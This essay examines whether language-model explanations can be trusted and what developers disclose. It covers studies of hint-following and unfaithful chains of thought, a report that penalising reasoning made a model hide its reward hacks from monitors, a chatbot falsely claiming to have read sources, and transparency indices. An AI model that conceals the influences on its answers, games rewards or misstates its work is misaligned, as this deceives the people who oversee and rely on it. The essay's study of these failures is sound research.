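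Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, on two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, which was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints included statements that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

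In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the 2025 figure. This isn't good evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the standard for an acknowledgement was probably looser.

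The standard matters a great deal. Young's main figures come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that judged whether the reasoning actually relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of other models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the two methods disagree far more about some hints than others:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
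|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because a chain of thought can mention the opinion without identifying it as a reason for the answer. It can note what the professor thinks, work through the problem, and reach the same answer as if the opinion had played no part. A word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. A bank checking whether a model relied on an applicant's postcode needs the stricter standard.

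Most users also see less than the researchers did. A reasoning model typically produces a long chain of thought and then a shorter reply, and many products show only the reply or a summary of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the chain of thought with the reply in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. In 55.4% of cases, only the chain of thought contained words related to the hint. Both did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned one in a reply, although 93% of its chains of thought did.

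The 55.4% figure is probably somewhat too high because the search terms included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation". These can easily appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning, but are less likely to appear in a reply of a few sentences. Leaving something out of a short reply also isn't the same as hiding it. Even so, a patient who reads only the reply would often have no way to know about an influence that is explicit in the chain of thought.

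### The same tests on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of them correctly. When the researchers added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

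This hint is cruder than anything likely to appear in a clinic, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as an instruction. But a referral letter that says "known migraine" for a patient with a brain bleed is a similar hint. If the model then argues for migraine from the symptoms and doesn't mention the letter, the doctor may not realize that it is repeating the letter's diagnosis rather than giving an independent second opinion.

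The researchers also tried a subtler cue, showing the models three worked examples in which option B was always correct. This had almost no effect on whether the models favoured B, although a well-known 2023 study had found that such cues could influence models. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust or the questions may be easier, so the result doesn't settle whether such cues matter elsewhere in medicine.

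In another test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They consider this likely evidence, but not proof, that the stated steps often didn't determine the answer.

I would be more cautious still, were it not for the hint results.

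Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor would often give the same answer without one of them, even if she had relied on it the first time. Blacking out several clues together would be a fairer test.

In the same study, five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. The groups were small, but the result fits the distinction between plausibility and the other qualities, because people without medical training could judge how a reply read, and all the replies read well.

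### Explanations that predict

In experiments with planted hints, researchers know what caused the answer, but with real prompts they don't. Several other tests of faithfulness exist, and they don't measure quite the same thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates tests that change the text, tests that change the weights (for instance by making the model unlearn a fact that a reasoning step uses) and tests that examine the internal mechanism. It warns that training a model to improve on one measure may not improve its results on another.

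Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by a more practical standard, which is whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. In one case, the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the code does, the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names had misled it, and anyone who knew that could predict the effect of other names.

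An AI agent found this case by looking through the model's responses for odd behaviour, then editing the prompt 5 to 15 times to find the cause. A full investigation needs no access to the weights and costs one or two dollars, which would be a small expense for a bank with a disputed loan. The edits give solid evidence about the changes the agent tried, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of its written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They also found that three tools for reading a model's activations did not help another AI agent predict the effects of edits.

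After training on the results of these experiments, the models predicted more accurately whether a given edit would change their answer, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. This matters because an applicant usually doesn't know which edit to ask about, and so needs an open-ended explanation.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

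Developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so they have good reason to want it to be faithful. A common kind of misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. If a developer penalises plans to do this when they appear in the chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it.

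Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes what happened when such a penalty reached the reasoning by accident. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought.

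If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent), there were 126 at the end (46 silent). Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

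This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The direction of the effect is what one would expect, though, and it matters for banks and hospitals. If a company trains a model to write reasoning that customers find reassuring, that training could make the chain of thought more plausible but less faithful.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful to a developer. Even at the end of Google's run, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, and a monitor that catches that many is well worth having. But a loan applicant has only one decision to contest, and she can't tell whether the reasoning given for it left something out.

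### Citations and stated confidence

Since a model's account of its reasons is hard to trust, many products offer something easier to check. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and has the model answer with links to them. A doctor can then read a linked guideline and decide whether it supports the model's advice.

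A citation can support a claim without showing why the model made it. The model may have chosen a drug because of a hint in the prompt and then cited a guideline that happens to agree. Mannocci and colleagues built a system in which a conventional statistical model predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and a language model with access to a medical reference work makes its own prediction and explains it. The system shows that explanation only if the two predictions match, which they did 82% of the time in a preliminary test. But the two models can agree for different reasons. The conventional one might have relied on the patient's weight while the language model wrote a well-sourced paragraph about her glucose level.

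Citations also often fail to support the claims they accompany. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, checked seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support. Newer models may well do better. A citation can make an answer more convincing to readers who never open the link, whether or not the source supports the answer.

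A model can also state how confident it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, *n*_b is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 7.5 points.

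Good calibration isn't enough. A model that is right 70% of the time and says "70%" after every answer has a calibration error of zero, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to double-check. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions and found something close to this. GPT-4o separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any other model, yet its average confidence differed between them by only 5.4 points. It got 74% of the questions right and stated an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, got 46% right and stated 76%. These models are old too, so a hospital would need to measure the one it plans to use, on its own kind of cases.

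Two other numbers can look like confidence. In the Shapley example, the model had a 90% chance of writing "decline" for an application with both words, which is not the chance that declining was the right decision. Some systems put the same question to a model many times and report how often the answers agree. Gemma would have scored high on that measure despite being wrong, because it gave the same kind of wrong answer about the random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts.

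## What do developers disclose, and whom does it serve?

A bank that can't rely on a model's explanation of its own reasons can still ask the developer what text the model was trained on, who tested it before release, how it performed, and whether next month's version will behave the same way. The developer already knows many of the answers, and publishing them wouldn't require any progress in interpreting the model's weights.

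The main attempt to measure how much developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people build products on, and nearly all those in the index are language models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth zero or one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover how people get and use it.

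A company earns a point on an indicator by publishing specific information, such as its five largest sources of licensed training data. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct them or publish more. The companies' responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

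IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic was fourth with 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 41, but without the top three it would have been 30.

| Subject | Average | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
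| How people use the model | 25% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% | 100% | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| Risks and tests for them | 32% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Companies publish most about the rules their customers must follow and least about what they put into the model. IBM shows that a developer can publish nearly everything on the list, but its model was modest. Granite 3 has 8 billion weights, and IBM put its total cost at $10 million. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about the models that outsiders think took the most computing power to train.

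### Are developers becoming more secretive?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes this as a decline in transparency after a year of improvement, but the three averages aren't really comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the researchers reworked the other 36. Some became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

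The number of companies also changed, from 10 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and so did how the researchers collected evidence. In 2023 they looked for public information themselves. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and could disclose new facts in them, and these disclosures accounted for much of that year's improvement. In 2025 seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six. The companies that wrote their own scored 54 on average, and the rest scored 25.

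The average score of the nine companies included in both 2024 and 2025 dropped from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the headline fall. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM and Writer improved. The six companies present in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025. These figures still reflect changes in the indicators as well as changes in the companies' behaviour.

Particular facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). So some developers probably did become more secretive, but by much less than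 17 points.

The third edition came out on 9 December 2025 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025), and there doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. Developers have since replaced the models covered in the third edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so their current practice may be better or worse.

### System cards

Most leading developers publish a system card or model card with each major release, reporting the model's tests, limits and intended uses. The card for GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words long, about two hours' reading, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a guide to 28 recent models from nine developers.

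The length of these documents is a poor guide to how much they cover. Wan and colleagues found that they generally leave out essential facts about the model itself. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for information such as the model's size and design. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four published results on risks at the time of release. This pattern serves developers, because good results help them sell a model and a published list of risks could help someone sue them.

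No company adequately disclosed how much its models' training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate them. If a model scores 90% on a medical exam, a hospital would want to know whether the questions were in its training data, because the model could have scored well by memorising the answers.

### What nobody can learn without the training data

A bank that tests its model with altered postcodes may find that the model treats one district worse, but without the training data the bank will struggle to find the cause. *Tracing the Data Trail*, which reviews 95 publications, argues that records of where data came from could help separate bias in the sources from bias that the model's design or training introduced. A developer could then label or remove the text responsible. The same records could help trace a false medical claim to its source website.

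People also can't find out whether a developer used their work or personal details, such as their medical history, to train a model. Even if they could, the review found no general method for erasing one person's data from a finished model. Sometimes the developer may not know much more than they do, because many public datasets come without a clear licence and developers increasingly train on text that other models wrote. If the first model learned from biased or copyrighted text, the second can inherit the problem, and anyone looking for the source has to search both models' unknown training data.

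With the data, researchers can sometimes connect a decision to particular examples. The review describes a method called a wrapper box, in which a language model turns each case into a list of numbers and a much simpler program makes the decision. The simpler program might compare a new loan application with the most similar past ones and copy the majority outcome. The applicant could then see which past cases counted against her. The method explains only the simpler program's decision, so it can't explain a paragraph that a chatbot wrote.

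If developers published their training data, people could search it for a name or an exam question. Software can already do this with FineWeb, a public collection of web text containing 15 trillion tokens. But finding a sentence in the data wouldn't show that the sentence influenced a given answer.

### What downloadable weights add

Researchers who can download a model's weights can study its activations, which they can't do through a chat window. *Tracing the Data Trail* reports that in two small open-weight models, the activations predicted with 84% accuracy whether the model was about to make something up. They also indicated whether a question had appeared in the training data, which partly makes up for researchers not having that data.

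An organisation can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send confidential records to anyone else, and the model won't change unless the organisation replaces it. In another study in the review, two such models, without extra training, extracted the outcomes of 400 French appeal court cases nearly as accurately as the best systems.

Yet "open" often means only that anyone can download the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium showed that fuller openness is possible by releasing the weights, data and training code of its national model.

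| What an outsider wants to do | Closed model | Weights only | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a prompt and compare the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep confidential prompts in-house | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Study the activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether a test question was in the training data | Rarely | By estimate | By searching |
| Get a full account of one answer | No | No | No |

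In the 2025 index, the five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. Among the open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, averaged about 30. Writer, a developer that did not release its model's weights, scored 72. A hospital that mainly wants to know how a developer trained and tested a model may therefore learn more about a well-documented closed model than about a poorly documented open-weight one.

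### The reasons for withholding

Developers most openly cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic responded that the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals work out its methods. Wan and colleagues observe that a company can be very transparent under current conditions, and IBM and Writer did publish their computing power and costs. The example of IBM and Writer doesn't fully answer the competition argument, since a company with one of the best models in the world has more to lose by revealing its methods. But the argument is weak for facts that would hardly help a rival, such as the share of training text in Spanish.

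Legal exposure probably matters at least as much, though companies have little reason to say so. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A developer that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. That risk explains the secrecy but is a weaker justification for it, because an author can hardly enforce her rights if she can't find out who copied her book. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, so they may have less choice about disclosure in future.

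Google warned that attackers who know its data sources could plant harmful text in them, which is called data poisoning. That is a fair reason to withhold a list of exact web pages, but a weak reason to withhold roughly how much of the text is medical. Developers can also discuss security without revealing much. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their weights from theft.

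Privacy is a good reason not to put raw training data online, since it may contain names, addresses and health records. But a developer can describe a dataset without publishing it, or let an auditor inspect it privately. The privacy argument would be stronger if companies were clearer with their users. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't explain in their privacy policies whether and how they remove a user's data from the training data on request.

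### Who can use what developers publish?

In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers averaged 23. One likely reason is that corporate customers have lawyers and engineers who ask about training data before signing a contract, while someone who downloads a chatbot app doesn't.

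Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026): 250 end-users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers. Among end-users, 28% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

Respondents also rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, privacy information and independent audits, from 1 to 5. They then said whether an AI tool they used had each one. The researchers put both answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted:

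$$\text{gap}=100\cdot\frac{\bar r-1}{4}-100\cdot\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n_{\text{yes}}+n_{\text{no}}}$$

Here r̄ is a group's average rating, and the two *n*s are the numbers of people who answered "yes" and "no" when asked whether the tool had the feature. The gap for confidence indicators, which tell users how sure the model is, was 55 points for end-users, 29 for builders and 30 for policymakers. Suppose each group rated these indicators 4.4 on average, which becomes 85 on the new scale. Then 30% of end-users would have thought their tool had the feature, compared with 56% of builders and 55% of policymakers.

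Across all 13 features, the paper's text gives mean gaps of 35 points for end-users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers, while a chart in the same paper gives 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0. The differences are small, and in both sets of figures the gap is largest for end-users and smallest for builders.

I wouldn't read much into the size of any one gap, because importance ratings and availability percentages measure different things. Comparing the gaps across groups is more informative. All three groups gave nearly the same importance ratings, averaging 82 to 84, so the differences come almost entirely from perceived availability, which was 47% for end-users, 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers.

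These are perceptions, however, and people may have had different tools in mind. The calculation also leaves out everyone who answered "I don't know", including 121 of the 400 respondents on the question about independent audits. Smith and colleagues see the gaps as a sign of power, because builders have more say over which features exist. The results fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if builders were better at finding features in menus and privacy settings.

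Awareness of system cards differed even more. Only 29% of end-users had heard of or used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. Among those who knew of them, end-users rated their usefulness 69 out of 100, and builders rated it 80.

How the researchers recruited respondents may have widened these differences. They recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through their own professional networks. Policymakers came mostly from the networks. According to the paper's main text, builders came mainly from Prolific, but according to the appendix, they came mainly from the networks. A builder who knows a transparency researcher is more likely than most to have heard of a system card. Two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, so the percentages shouldn't be generalized to users worldwide.

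A patient can benefit from a system card she never reads, as she does from drug trials she has never heard of, if someone competent reads it and can act on it. But she wants other things for herself. When Smith and colleagues asked end-users to imagine consulting a chatbot about a four-hour headache and to pick the three most useful features, 74% chose sources and 66% an explanation. A statement of what the system shouldn't be used for was chosen by 44%, compared with 12% when the question was about the magnetic north pole. Only 6% chose public documentation and 4% independent audits, although respondents had rated every feature as important when they didn't have to choose.

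Giving people what they pick won't necessarily inform them. In the sample explanation for the headache question, the chatbot claimed to have reviewed medical articles and health websites. A language model answering without a search tool hasn't done that, however reassuring the claim sounds. A confidence figure is also little help if it's almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A company could close both gaps in the survey without making patients any better at spotting a bad answer.

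### Builders don't agree either

People who build AI systems don't all want the same information. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of one large technology company who had built systems that combine several language-model agents. In such a system, one agent might read a loan application, another check it against the bank's rules, and a third write to the applicant.

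When asked about transparency, one builder wanted users to know what a tool can't do. Another thought it was too early to worry about users and wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could fix bugs. Others suggested showing the agents' conversation as a group chat, measuring bias in the output, or publishing the code so outsiders could repeat the results. Naik and colleagues sort these ideas by whether they serve developers, users or the people who govern the system. The sample is far too small to show which view is most common, but it shows that "more transparency" can be an unclear instruction even within one company.

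The ideas can also conflict. A complete log of the agents' messages would overwhelm a loan applicant, while a short summary might omit what an auditor needs. People can share a goal and still need different information to pursue it. Smith and colleagues found that all three of their groups want accuracy and privacy, yet they conclude that no single standard will suit everyone.

One builder said that businesses need transparency before they can rely on these systems, but they first want proof that the systems work, so transparency gets put off. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late for the loan applicant. If the first agent misread her income and the others repeated the mistake, a log of their messages would show where the wrong number came in, even though nobody could explain the computation inside any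 of the agents. But the bank would need to have started keeping the log before she complained.

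## What do surveys of explainability research conclude?

Surveys review the literature on explainability, partly to help readers choose among dozens of methods for getting better explanations from a language model. They also say why explanations matter, usually claiming that people in medicine, finance and law can't trust or use a model they don't understand. Later papers cite the surveys for that claim, so it matters what the surveys base it on.

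Atakishiyev and colleagues describe *Explainability for Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), as the first detailed study of the subject. It sorts explanation methods by how people adapt a model to a task. In fine-tuning, a developer further trains a fairly small model, typically with up to a billion weights, on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. In prompting, someone gives a much larger model instructions or examples without changing its weights. This division suited the research of 2023, much of which concerned BERT, a Google model from 2018 that is good at classifying text but can't hold a conversation. *From Understanding to Utilization*, by Luo and Specia (2024), also covers how developers can use explanations to edit and improve a model.

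### Two versions of one review

Two texts titled *Towards Transparent AI* came out in 2025, and the second is best treated as a revision of the first. Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) appeared in June, and Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) appeared in September without the word "Large" in the subtitle. Three of the four June authors are among the seven September authors, including the first and the last. Both texts sort methods by the design of the Transformer, and both contain a table of 24 methods, 23 of which are the same. The September text is longer and adds formulas for judging explanations, but counting the two as independent reviews would count the same evidence twice.

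The June and September versions sometimes list different models for the same method. For SEA-CoT, which checks a chain of thought for consistency, the June table lists GPT-3.5 and the September table lists LLaMA-2. For a method that looks for the words a prediction depends on, the model changes from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B. The September entries may be corrections, but that version's text and table credit SEA-CoT to different groups of researchers. A bank choosing a method from either table should check the original paper.

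The June version has a useful column, missing from the September one, that shows whether a method needs access to the inside of the model. It marks 14 of the 24 methods as needing it. A hospital that can reach its model only through a chat window can't use any of those 14.

### Where a chain of thought belongs

Palikhe and colleagues divide models into three groups. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text at once and mostly classify it. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-4, write one token at a time, each based only on the tokens before it. Encoder-decoder models, such as Google's T5, have one part that reads the input and another that writes the output.

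Atakishiyev and colleagues instead ask whether a method explains a single output or the model's internal workings. Herrera is more interested in purpose and audience, and borrows a distinction between explanations for people who study and debug a model and explanations for users, patients and the public. A chain of thought therefore ends up in a different place in each review:

| Review | Sorts explanations by | Where a chain of thought goes |
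|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | How people adapt the model | Prompting |
| Palikhe and colleagues | Design of the Transformer | Decoder-only models |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Single output or internal workings | Single output |
| Herrera | Purpose and audience | Depends on who reads it |

These choices affect what a reader expects from the method. The June version of *Towards Transparent AI* presents a chain of thought as a way of "turning opaque predictions into interpretable rationales". Atakishiyev and colleagues more carefully point out that a model that writes that 10 apples minus 3 plus 5 makes 12 may have done the sum, or may have matched a familiar pattern that ends in 12. A bank that read only the first review could easily mistake a chain of thought for a record of how the model decided, but the experiments with planted hints show that a chain of thought often leaves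 out a decisive factor.

Sorting by model design also leaves an odd gap in the survey by Palikhe and colleagues. It has a heading for "self-explanation", in which a model gives an answer and then justifies it, but only under encoder-decoder models. There is no such heading under decoder-only models, which include ChatGPT, even though asking a chatbot "why?" is probably the most common way people get an explanation from a language model.

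Whether the explanation comes before or after the answer matters more than the design, because only text written before the answer can have influenced it. Atakishiyev and colleagues separate methods that explain first from methods that predict first, so their classification is the most useful of the four for deciding how far to trust a written explanation. Herrera's approach helps with deciding how much detail a reader needs. In one of the paper's examples, an essay-grading assistant gives students feedback based on a chain of thought. A developer might read the same text to find out why the assistant marks some essays too harshly, and would want much more detail than the student.

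### Which papers and which models?

Both versions of *Towards Transparent AI* call themselves systematic. In medicine, a systematic review normally lists the databases searched, the search terms and the rules for excluding papers, so that others can repeat the search. Neither version gives any of these. Atakishiyev and colleagues don't describe a search either, and call the studies in their first table "selected representative" ones. Herrera describes the paper as a conceptual and normative reflection and lists "lack of empirical grounding" among its limitations. Informally chosen papers are fine for mapping a field, but they are a weak basis for saying what most research finds, because readers can't tell what the reviewers left out.

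The models used as examples for explainability methods are often old. The September table lists BERT for eight of its 24 methods, and T5, BART or similar encoder-decoder models for another eight. The remaining eight involve decoder-only models, the design behind today's chatbots, and the newest of these are LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023.

Atakishiyev and colleagues' October 2025 review is more up to date, since they have revised it to include work from 2026. Its table on internal workings lists a study of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text. Even so, 15 of the 35 studies in that table used some version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and all five of the review's examples of feature attribution used BERT or a closely related model. At least one entry in the table is also doubtful, because it lists GPT-3, which has 96 layers, as the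 model in a study of Transformers with two layers or fewer.

The reviewers' own tests are small. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed the model Video-LLaMA2 four driving scenes they had picked from a public dataset, and asked it why the car acted as it did and what would have happened otherwise. It answered well in three scenes. In the fourth, its first explanation was wrong, and it couldn't justify that explanation when they followed up. This shows that the model can fail, but four scenes are too few to estimate how often.

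Herrera's examples are invented, and the longest is about a lender's scoring program rather than an opaque language model. The program refuses a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 580 and an income of $25,000. SHAP scores show which facts counted against the applicant, and a language model turns the scores into sentences. When the applicant asks about a higher income, the language model replies that about $43,000 would probably have led to approval. This is a good use of a language model, but the model is explaining another program's decision. If the language model had made the decision itself, the lender would still have the problem described in the earlier sections.

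### Following the citations

The clearest claim that opacity keeps language models out of use is in the June version of *Towards Transparent AI*, which calls opacity "a significant obstacle to the adoption of LLMs" in high-stakes fields. The introduction repeats the concern about health, finance and law without a citation. A later passage on why explainability is essential in those fields cites Zhao and colleagues and a 2019 article by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

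The September version adds citations, but they provide little support. To support its claim that opacity is a critical problem in healthcare, finance and law, it cites an article on the future of infectious-disease consultations, a literature review on language models in finance, and a paper presenting a model for the US legal system. Judging by their titles, these works may well discuss opacity, but none appears to study whether hospitals, banks or courts have turned models down because of it.

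In another passage, the same version says that explanations have become critical for trust, accountability and legal compliance. The four papers it cites for this are about a model for biomedical text, models trained on computer code, planning personalised lessons, and cheap ways to train a Portuguese–English translator. The review cites the same four earlier as examples of what language models can do, where they fit much better. Someone probably reused the reference numbers by mistake.

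Herrera says that the opacity of language models poses serious challenges to accountability, safety and user trust, and cites Zhao and colleagues and Luo and Specia. Luo and Specia say that explanations foster users' trust, and cite Zhao and colleagues, who say that explanations build appropriate trust but cite nobody. The point about trust therefore traces back to one unsourced sentence, though readers who find it in all three reviews might think it well established.

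Herrera relies on a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei for the stronger claim that opacity keeps models out of some uses, such as approving loans. Amodei heads a company that sells language models and presumably hears why customers hesitate, so his opinion has some value. But he also argues in the essay for more investment in interpretability, and his impression can't replace figures on who uses the models and who doesn't.

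Atakishiyev and colleagues say that false statements, bias and opacity together "hinder the applicability" of language models in safety-critical work. They cite a 2020 article on AI and human values by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, which came out two years before ChatGPT and so can't contain evidence of how hospitals or banks responded to chatbots. Grouping the three problems together also makes the claim hard to test. If a hospital rejects a model that invents drug doses, the invented doses may be the reason, and the hospital might accept an equally opaque model that got the doses right.

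Another claim repeated from one review to the next is that a lack of transparency can lead to harmful content and hallucinations (fluent but false statements). Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 paper for it, and the June version of *Towards Transparent AI* says almost the same thing with no citation. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because a model makes things up as a result of what it computes and would do so even if its developers understood every step. Opacity is still a concern because it makes the fault harder to find and fix.

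So none of these citations clearly leads to adoption data. Opacity may still be a barrier, but a paper that cites these reviews as evidence is mostly relying on other people's assertions.

The reviews mention some experiments in which people trusted AI too much. Herrera describes a 2025 study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju that compared ordinary explanation dashboards with conversational ones. The conversational dashboards increased trust and perceived understanding only slightly, but they made people significantly more likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't, especially when a language model ran the conversation. In another study that Herrera cites, a language model helped non-experts spot phishing emails and network intrusions, but they sometimes accepted wrong answers because the model sounded confident. A fluent explanation may therefore persuade wary doctors to trust a model without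 making the model more reliable.

### No agreed test of faithfulness

The reviews agree that explanation methods need more computation as models grow, and that researchers have no accepted way to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. Some of this agreement also comes from repeating earlier papers. The June version cites Luo and Specia for all four of its research challenges, and the September version cites Zhao and colleagues for the claim that researchers often have no correct explanation to compare against. But the conclusion about measuring faithfulness has better support than the one about adoption, because the reviews themselves use tests that give conflicting results.

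The September version gives formulas for two common tests. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability the model gives its answer when it sees the whole input *x*, and let *r* be the words that an explanation picks out as the reason:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

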